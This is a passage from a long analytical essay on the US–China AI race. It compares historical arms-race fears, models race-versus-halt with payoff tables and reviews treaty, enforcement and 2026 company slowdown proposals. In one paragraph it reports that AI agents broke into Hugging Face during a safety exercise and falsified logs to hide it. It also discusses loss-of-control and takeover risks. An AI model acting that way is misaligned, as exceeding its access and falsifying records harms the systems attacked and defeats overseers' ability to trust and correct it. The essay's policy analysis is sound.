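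In his memoirs, Sakharov judged that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it. He knew the Soviet bomb project from the inside, though as a young physicist he had no part in the leaders' decisions. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him as saying he worked on the bomb mainly out of an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", a feeling many of the Americans had about their own work.

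Even if Sakharov was right about Soviet leaders, Truman's decision may not have been necessary. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* argues that Oppenheimer's committee was basically correct, and some of Goncharov's evidence supports this. In 1952 the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons, so it could roughly have matched the Layer Cake without a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists would also have had no American hydrogen bomb test from which to learn that a better design existed.

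They might still have found that design later. Sakharov had described its basic idea in January 1949, and a colleague was urging the theorists to pursue it in 1952. If the United States had waited, it would then have had to catch up. Its first large test came two years and nine months after Truman's announcement. That is a long time to be behind, though much less alarming for a country that already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

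### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American analysts feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

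The American intelligence agencies disagreed about the numbers. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts each had made a year earlier. The table compares them with two later estimates.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
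| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Intelligence agencies, late 1963 | 4, excluding the test range | 105 to 120 |

The September 1961 figures come from an estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The last row is based on a later estimate, also in the State Department's published records, that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers at one site. If that is right, the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was almost 40 times too high, and even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times too high.

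Agents, intercepted communications and photographs settled the question in late 1961, according to an essay by the CIA (1975). The September estimate was that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were very cumbersome, while they developed a smaller one. They had still built more than a hundred launchers by October 1963. So they were racing, but several years later and on a much smaller scale than the Americans had feared.

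The Air Force did not accept the new figures. It still thought there were about 50 launchers, partly because Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" suggested that the Soviets had them. This reasoning was circular, since many people had taken the supposed missiles as evidence of Moscow's aggressive intentions.

Washington didn't slow its own missile programme when it learned that it wasn't behind the Soviets. In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Soviets publicly that the United States knew this. Belfield speculates that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The estimate itself remained secret, so most of the people who had supported the build-up could go on believing in the missile gap.

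Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, did see it. He had been so sure war was coming that he didn't join RAND's pension scheme, and he had worked 70-hour weeks to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat" and had made the world less safe.

The CIA has defended its analysts. Its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that their estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA has an interest in defending them, but the first Soviet tests did come early, and nobody had good photographs of the missile sites. The forecasters' worst mistake was to assume that a country able to build missiles would build as many as possible.

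### Germ weapons

Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). President Nixon renounced the American weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). In April 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975.

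The Soviet Union also signed the treaty, but broke it. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it decided to start a large new programme some time between 1969 and 1971. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. The programme lasted about twenty years. President Yeltsin ordered an end to it and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty. A former senior official of the programme defected the same year, and by then, according to *Nuclear blindness*, Britain and the United States were certain enough to challenge Moscow openly.

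Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that an authoritarian rival will exploit restraint. But a false belief about the Americans may also have driven the Soviet programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, American intelligence ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s implying that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. This may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped working on such weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), reporting on a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, adds that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same.

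Moscow's records of the decision are still secret, so nobody can say how much this mattered. Zilinskas describes another motive that had little to do with Washington, which was that Soviet biology had fallen behind and its scientists "play[ed] the military card" to get support for genetic engineering. Altman's reported warning about a Chinese AGI project served a similar purpose.

Although the Soviet Union cheated, giving up germ weapons doesn't seem to have hurt the United States much. Moscow gained no obvious military or political advantage from its programme, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The premise that the other side would go on building the weapon anyway (P1) was true here, but it didn't follow that the United States should have stayed ahead.

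### What happened after the builders learned the truth

The fear of a German bomb was mistaken by 1942, and the fear of a missile gap was greatly exaggerated. But the rival did go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and with germ weapons. Four cases can't show how often such fears are right, especially since people remember the dramatic mistakes. A reader made roughly this complaint about Belfield's essay, which concentrates on the first two cases. Belfield replied that he meant it as a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure how common such mistakes are.

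American forecasts of Soviet weapons also erred in both directions. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500, but the Soviet Union had only 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956. Earlier, American officials had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take about a decade, but it took four years.

Los Alamos kept working on the bomb after the fear of a German rival proved wrong, and Washington kept building missiles after the missile gap proved not to exist. By then each project had staff, money and new reasons to continue. A lab that says it races only because China does could say now what evidence about China would persuade it to stop.

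The leader's work also helped its rival in both nuclear cases. Soviet scientists used stolen American designs for the atomic bomb and learned from American tests that a better hydrogen bomb was possible. Chinese labs have benefited from American models in much the same way.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

If the superpowers had decided against the hydrogen bomb, no company would have built one to sell. Oppenheimer's committee wanted the government to tell the public that the weapon had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". AI, however, has a commercial market, and OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers even if everyone in Washington stopped believing that China was racing to superintelligence. Correcting a mistaken fear would therefore do less to slow AI than it could have done to slow missiles.

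Because companies sell their AI models, outsiders can test a Chinese model soon after its release, which also makes a mistake like the missile gap less likely. But they can't test what a lab will build next, and the missile forecasts were wrong about what the Soviet Union would build next. Belfield suggests watching for signs of a secret sprint, such as researchers who stop publishing, unexplained computing power or a jump in government spending.

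The larger difference is that AI may endanger whoever builds it. worldspiritsockpuppet's *AI as a Trojan horse race* describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Earlier weapons also sometimes harmed the people who made them. In 1937 a Soviet scientist caught plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. Heisenberg's worry about the atmosphere is a closer parallel to the fear of superintelligence, because he feared a disaster that the weapon could cause the first time it worked.

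An American atomic bomb was safer for Americans than a German one, but halt advocates doubt that the same is true of superintelligence. If they are right, the nuclear cases make racing look better than it would be with AI.

The earlier cases may also make restraint look better than it would be with AI. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend doing without the hydrogen bomb because the United States had atomic bombs, and Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had hydrogen bombs as well. A country that fell behind on superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons, but they might not deter a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

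## Why do halt advocates say the race is chosen?

Halt advocates mostly agree that a country that stopped alone could lose its lead. They want both superpowers to stop, and they say the race exists only because people in Washington, Beijing and a few companies keep choosing it. In the imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps explaining that he wants a mutual pause, and his opponent keeps answering as if he wanted America to stop alone. Real opponents do this too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. AEI replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

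Halt advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction, whoever made it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty based on that claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence.

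In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety group at MIT, calls Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, or "entente", a delusion. Mateusz quotes Tegmark's description of the contest as a "suicide race". PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, gives its answers in its *FAQ*, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the case in the language of military strategy.

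These writers often run four claims together:

- Nobody can win a race to build a system that nobody can control.
- The leader sets the pace, so the leader can slow it.
- Calling the race inevitable makes an agreement less likely.
- Few companies make the chips, so governments could enforce a halt.

The claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept any of them without the others.

### Can anybody win?

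Tegmark argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says any company that claims to be keeping such a plan from competitors is lying, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to have the plan.

The lack of a published plan is good evidence that nobody has solved the problem yet, but weak evidence that nobody will solve it in time. A method of control can also make a model more valuable, as RLHF did, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

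If superintelligence is uncontrollable, the first claim is true. The dispute is about how likely it is to be uncontrollable. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that Amodei may think permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than such a catastrophe. This is a guess, but it would explain how someone can share many of Tegmark's fears and still want to race.

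Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They start by assuming, as advocates of racing do, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

Halt advocates argue that a new AI system could overpower a nuclear-armed state only if it improved very suddenly, because otherwise the rival would catch up or interfere. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. A rival who saw the jump coming would have a strong reason to attack data centres before the project finished. The leader would lose its advantage if spies could steal the system, but preventing theft would make an attack look more attractive. Even a controlled system would give the few people who ran it enormous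 power over their own country.

This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is weaker against an insider who expects a lead to be useful but not decisive. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over research that looked harmless, though they think it might if it could see AI rapidly improving itself. The argument shows that winning would be dangerous, not that it would be impossible, but that may be enough for the advocates.

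### A game for two countries

How much danger is enough depends on what each country stands to gain. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or halt, and assign the following illustrative values to the possible outcomes.

- Building superintelligence first and keeping control of it is worth 10.
- A mutual halt is worth 6.
- The rival's victory is worth −5.
- A disaster is worth −90 to both.

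If the rival halts and racing alone carries a risk p of disaster, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. That is more than the 6 from a mutual halt only if p is below 4%. The threshold is this low because victory is worth only 4 more than a mutual halt, while disaster is worth 96 less.

Now suppose the rival races alone, with a 20% risk of disaster. A country that halts can expect 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−90), which is −22. If it joins with an even chance of winning, and the risk becomes q, it can expect 2.5(1 − q) − 90q, or 2.5 − 92.5q. Joining is therefore better unless it raises the risk above about 26.5%. The table shows what one country can expect when the risk is 20% if one side races and 25% if both do.

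| | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We halt | 6 | −22 |
| We race | −10 | −20.6 |

If both countries halt, neither gains by racing, and if both race, neither gains by halting alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, though each country would be far better off if both halted. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best to race whatever the other does. With these payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk from racing alone is below 4%.

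*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, finds the same kind of threshold. If, compared with a mutual halt, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing against a rival who has stopped makes sense only when the risk of disaster is below 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A rival who has really stopped can't win, so the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, and fear of a Chinese victory is no reason to race if China has halted.

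That fear matters a lot when a country isn't sure what its rival will do. With the payoffs in the table, halting is better if the rival is at least 8% likely to halt too. If a rival's victory is worth −50 instead of −5, that likelihood has to be at least 56%. The confidence a country needs also depends on the risk. The next table goes back to −5 for a rival's victory and assumes that a joint race is a quarter more dangerous than a race by one country.

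| Risk if one country races | Risk if both race | What a country should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.75% | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5% | 6.25% | Halt if the rival is at least 86% likely to halt |
| 10% | 12.5% | Halt if the rival is at least 43% likely to halt |
| 20% | 25% | Halt if the rival is at least 8% likely to halt |
| 30% | 37.5% | Halt, whatever the rival does |

Katzke and Futerman say that an agreement can work even if the means of checking it are far from perfect, because both sides have so much to lose by racing. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. A country should hold back if the other is at least 11% likely to do so. This fits the fourth row of the table but not the second. PauseAI reports that AI researchers in general put the chance of a very bad outcome at 5% (the median)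 or 14% (the mean), and that safety researchers average 30%. A government that agreed with the safety researchers could accept a poorly checked treaty or even stop alone, but one that agreed with the median AI researcher would want a treaty that was very hard to break.

More elaborate models give similar results. Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races runs a 15% risk of disaster. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-take-all race decided mostly by capability, they find that racing is the only stable choice if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed, but readers can check the algebra.

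In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding the risk of misuse or misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

The insiders are right that a country usually has a reason to race if it expects its rival to race, and that it can't end the race by stopping. But the same country could have good reason to stop if it expected its rival to stop, as the halt advocates correctly point out. In the middle rows of the table, the race continues because each side expects the other to race. That expectation could change, but neither country can change it alone.

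The game leaves a lot out. Each country is a single player that chooses once, whereas in reality American labs also race each other and governments can change their minds. Both countries also see the same risks, which is probably the game's least realistic assumption.

### Does calling the race inevitable make it so?

In the game, a country's forecast about its rival can change what it ought to do. Suppose the risk is 20%. Washington should halt if it thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would honour a halt, but it should race if insiders then persuade it that the chance is only 5%. Beijing will see this and have a reason to race as well, which will make the insiders seem to have been right.

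Musk may be an example. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Other developers can now point to his company, xAI, as a reason to continue. *The Hopium Wars* makes the stronger claim that the West following Amodei's strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same.

American talk of an AI race could plausibly help cause one, but halt advocates have not measured this effect. The evidence doesn't suggest that such talk comes close to guaranteeing a race, since China still doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence after years of it.

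They also overstate how much talking about the race differently could achieve. If every American lab stopped calling the race inevitable, the Chinese government would still want to see what was happening in their data centres. Halt advocates themselves don't sound very hopeful about the present. Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

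Even if governments won't agree this year, that doesn't mean they can't. Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. An official who believes that has no reason to pay for inspectors or better chip monitoring, and without them a treaty would be difficult to enforce.

### How much can the leader slow down?

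PauseAI says that AGI isn't inevitable because building it takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of extremely complex hardware. This is a fair point, since superintelligence won't appear unless investors, governments and engineers keep working towards it. Most of the money and computing power is American.

It follows that the United States can slow AI development, but not that it can stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. These figures are close to the measured lag of Chinese models, and they show that the halt advocates with the most detailed plan don't believe one country can end the race.

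The estimates are for how long others would take to reach today's frontier. Chinese labs could take years longer to reach superintelligence without American models to follow, but an official afraid of losing will probably assume they would move quickly.

Roussel and colleagues describe a further problem in their model: when a country's lead is big enough for it to pause, a follower may see its best chance to overtake. Suppose the lead is twice what the follower would gain by skipping safety work. By their formulas, the leader does best to pause whatever happens, but the follower still races unless disaster is nearly four times as bad as victory is good. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful without changing the follower's behavior.

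Tegmark thinks countries could go much of the way toward halting AGI development without a treaty. Each country would allow AI tools it knows how to control, such as systems that find drugs or drive cars, and ban AGI until its makers could show it was safe. The United States already regulates medicines and aircraft in roughly this way, and it adopted those rules in its own interest. He expects that once the United States and China had such rules for AI, they would press other countries to follow.

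In the two-country game, though, banning AGI alone is the best choice only for a government that puts the risk at about 25% or more. A government gains by banning a dangerous medicine even if its neighbours don't, because the medicine mostly harms the country that permits it. But banning AGI in one country doesn't protect its people from a system that somebody else builds.

Tegmark's better argument is that controllable tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. If so, a mutual halt is worth more than 6. If it is worth 9, racing against a country that has stopped is the better choice only if the risk is below 1%. China might value a halt less if it locked in an American lead. If China valued it at 2, racing would be its better choice up to a risk of 8%.

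### Could anybody enforce a halt?

Scher and colleagues have the most detailed answer. Their treaty would measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. At first they would need physical access to the chips, because they can't yet reliably check from a distance what a chip is doing. People could still use existing AI models, and developers could still build specialised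 systems such as self-driving cars.

A halt would be more practical than a ban on software, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make the best ones. But companies in the United States and allied countries control most of that supply, so Washington can restrict other countries' access to chips far more easily than they can restrict American access. China would therefore need inspectors in American data centres to trust a halt. It is also building its own chip industry, which will make the supply harder to control from abroad.

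Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would be easier to check if it covered only superintelligence projects. They cite political scientists who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Otherwise, inspectors either see too little to detect cheating or enough to learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail this test, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because of its size. They suggest keeping large training clusters away from computers the military uses, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets.

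This distinction is hard to maintain in 2026, because the companies trying to build superintelligence train their commercial models in the same data centres, and each new commercial model may be a step towards it. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore be hard to check, though it would cost the economy little. Scher and colleagues would instead ban all large training runs, which inspectors can recognise more easily. But their limit is less than a fifth of the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so it would also ban many ordinary products and cost the economy much more. That higher cost makes a mutual halt less valuable and increases the temptation to cheat.

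A state that cheated on a halt by hiding 10,000 H100s and keeping them 40 percent busy could train a model the size of GPT-5 in about six months, not counting experiments and failed runs. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which a large state could easily afford. But GPT-5 is not a superintelligence, and a state that wanted to get far ahead would probably have to hide many more chips.

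Katzke and Futerman say other countries could easily see the massive construction a superintelligence project would need. That is reasonable for new sites, but less so for chips a state already owns and could move into an ordinary-looking building. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but warn that states may build them. Moscow ran a germ weapons programme for about twenty years while party to a treaty banning such programmes. Neither paper estimates how many chips a determined state could hide, so it isn't clear whether inspectors could provide the 86% confidence a government might need at a 5% risk.

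Researchers keep finding algorithms that train equally good models with less computation, and so with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The transformer alone is thought to have cut this requirement by a factor of about seven.

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent use. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate for four years, the same ability would take 1/81 as many operations, which the sixteen chips could perform in about three weeks. A limit on chips alone would therefore fail fairly soon unless algorithmic progress slowed too. It might slow if researchers couldn't run large experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

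Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and research that would make cheating harder to detect. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. This part of the plan looks weak to me because an idea that a researcher has at home is harder to detect than a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a halt last. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They put more hope in joint safety research, which would help whoever first builds superintelligence to control it.

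### Would governments want a halt?

The table of risks shows that both governments can end up racing even if only one is unafraid. Suppose Washington puts the risk of racing alone at 20% and Beijing puts it at 3%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington knows this, so it will race too, even though it thinks the race is very dangerous. The same happens if the estimates are reversed.

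PauseAI answers that China has stricter AI rules than almost any other country, and that it was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. The Chinese Communist Party also has good reason to fear a technology it can't control. But many of China's rules are about censorship and registration, and mentioning a pause doesn't commit a government to anything. PauseAI's stronger argument is that China would want a treaty that guaranteed everyone else would stop. This is true only if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is dangerous enough.

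A government may be unafraid of superintelligence for either of two reasons. It may think that superintelligence is near and that its own developers can control it, in which case it will race. Or it may think that superintelligence is a long way off, as most of China's influential policy advisers reportedly do. Such a government would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, but it would still object to a treaty that banned ordinary large models or kept American inspectors in its data centres. China might therefore find it fairly easy to agree to the goal of a halt but much harder to agree to the means of checking it.

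Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted recently hired officials for dismissal, including most federal employees working on AI. Setting up an institute is also a very weak sign that a government would give up a technology it hopes will make it rich.

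Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders, since governments regulate nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. They propose starting with measures to share information and build confidence, then adding the costly restrictions later. Arms control has often developed this way. They recognise that chips and knowledge would spread in the meantime, which would make a full halt harder to enforce by the time governments wanted one.

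### What power would the enforcers have?

If only the United States and China agreed to a halt, others could still build superintelligence. If ten countries or companies were able to build it, and each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the halt, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. Halt advocates therefore want global enforcement, but disagree about how much force it needs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war may be enough, since no rational state would want to build superintelligence if it trusted that others weren't building it. Their argument works only for governments that believe superintelligence is dangerous.

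Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could take stronger measures to disrupt a project. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that runs the treaty. Amodei ranks China's ruling party as the actor most likely to use AI to seize power. The plan would give that party half the initial seats on a council that oversees much of the world's computing power and monitors AI researchers.

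These advocates admit that governments could abuse this system. They propose to limit its powers, share control among several countries and make its work transparent, and they point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. They mainly answer that the present course is worse, because a controllable superintelligence built by a private company would give unmatched power to perhaps one to ten people.

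That answer compares the inspectors with a superintelligence its owners can control, but Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to build one. If they are right, their better argument is that even oppressive inspectors are preferable to extinction. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% could reasonably fear the inspectors more.

It is also unclear when the enforcers would have to give up their powers. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agree that their methods work on a superintelligence, but they leave the exact conditions open. The council would have to decide whether those conditions had been met, and by then its members might be used to controlling the world's chips.

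## Has anyone offered to slow down, and who refused?

In 2026, leading American AI companies slowed some of their own work and asked for rules that would slow their rivals too. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about dangerous AI incidents, but neither is known to have offered the other a slowdown. The table shows the main actors' positions in early December.

| Actor | What it offered | On what condition | What it did |
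|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower growth in AI capabilities | Laws that bind its rivals, and a continuing lead over China | Delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people | Common standards for all developers | Paused some training in August and September |
| Google | A body to test frontier models | The whole industry takes part | Continued to release frontier models |
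| The White House | "Moderate" safety rules | No great economic cost, and no loss of the American lead | Tightened chip controls and agreed to an incident channel |
| Beijing | Cooperation to keep AI under human control | None stated, though it objects to chip controls | Agreed to the same channel |

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition follows from the argument for leading. But if every company adopted it, only the leader could have to pause, and in a close race no company would have to.

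The companies had new reasons to slow down that summer. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The next day, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind.

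An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July. On 12 September, Amodei took up its phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing, as he uses the word, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
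- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once.

In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons why he now wanted one. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

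Amodei also argued that companies could now make good use of extra time. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026, he considered models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument doesn't address his objection in January that others would keep building AI if the democracies slowed down. His answer to that objection was coordination and chip controls.

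Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and supported giving evaluators access. An endorsement requires little of a company, but OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. It later said it had paused at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had its own safety incidents to deal with, so it might have paused even if nobody had proposed pacing.

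Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of whether a company will slow down by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

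Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead. Anthropic was also moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late.

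Anthropic's second restriction applies for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody at the company may use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI suggested defining the levels with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that labs calculate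 perplexity differently, which makes comparisons between them difficult. OpenAI didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Why the companies didn't slow down together

One obstacle is that a court may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. This supports Amodei's original distinction between the two races. A government can make it legally safe for companies to slow down together, but until it does, companies that want to coordinate may have to act separately.

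Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body in July, and Siegler notes that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Google still released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Users who wanted a newer model that autumn could therefore get one whatever Anthropic did, though the releases don't show that Google would refuse a common limit.

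Some companies would gain from a slowdown. UA.News quotes Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that because each advance costs exponentially more, investors can see a clearer path to profit if the labs don't spend billions on an endless race. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although a broker also began recommending them that day. *AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, asks whether the companies were avoiding an emergency or seeking monopoly profits, and they could be doing both. A slowdown that binds everybody may profit the leaders, but a company that slows down alone risks losing customers, so Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than its support for a law.

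Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Banks have supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can fine them, whereas Anthropic could revise a voluntary arrangement when it became inconvenient. Anthropic's record supports him, because it had weakened its pledge to pause only seven months earlier. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, and in November he wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

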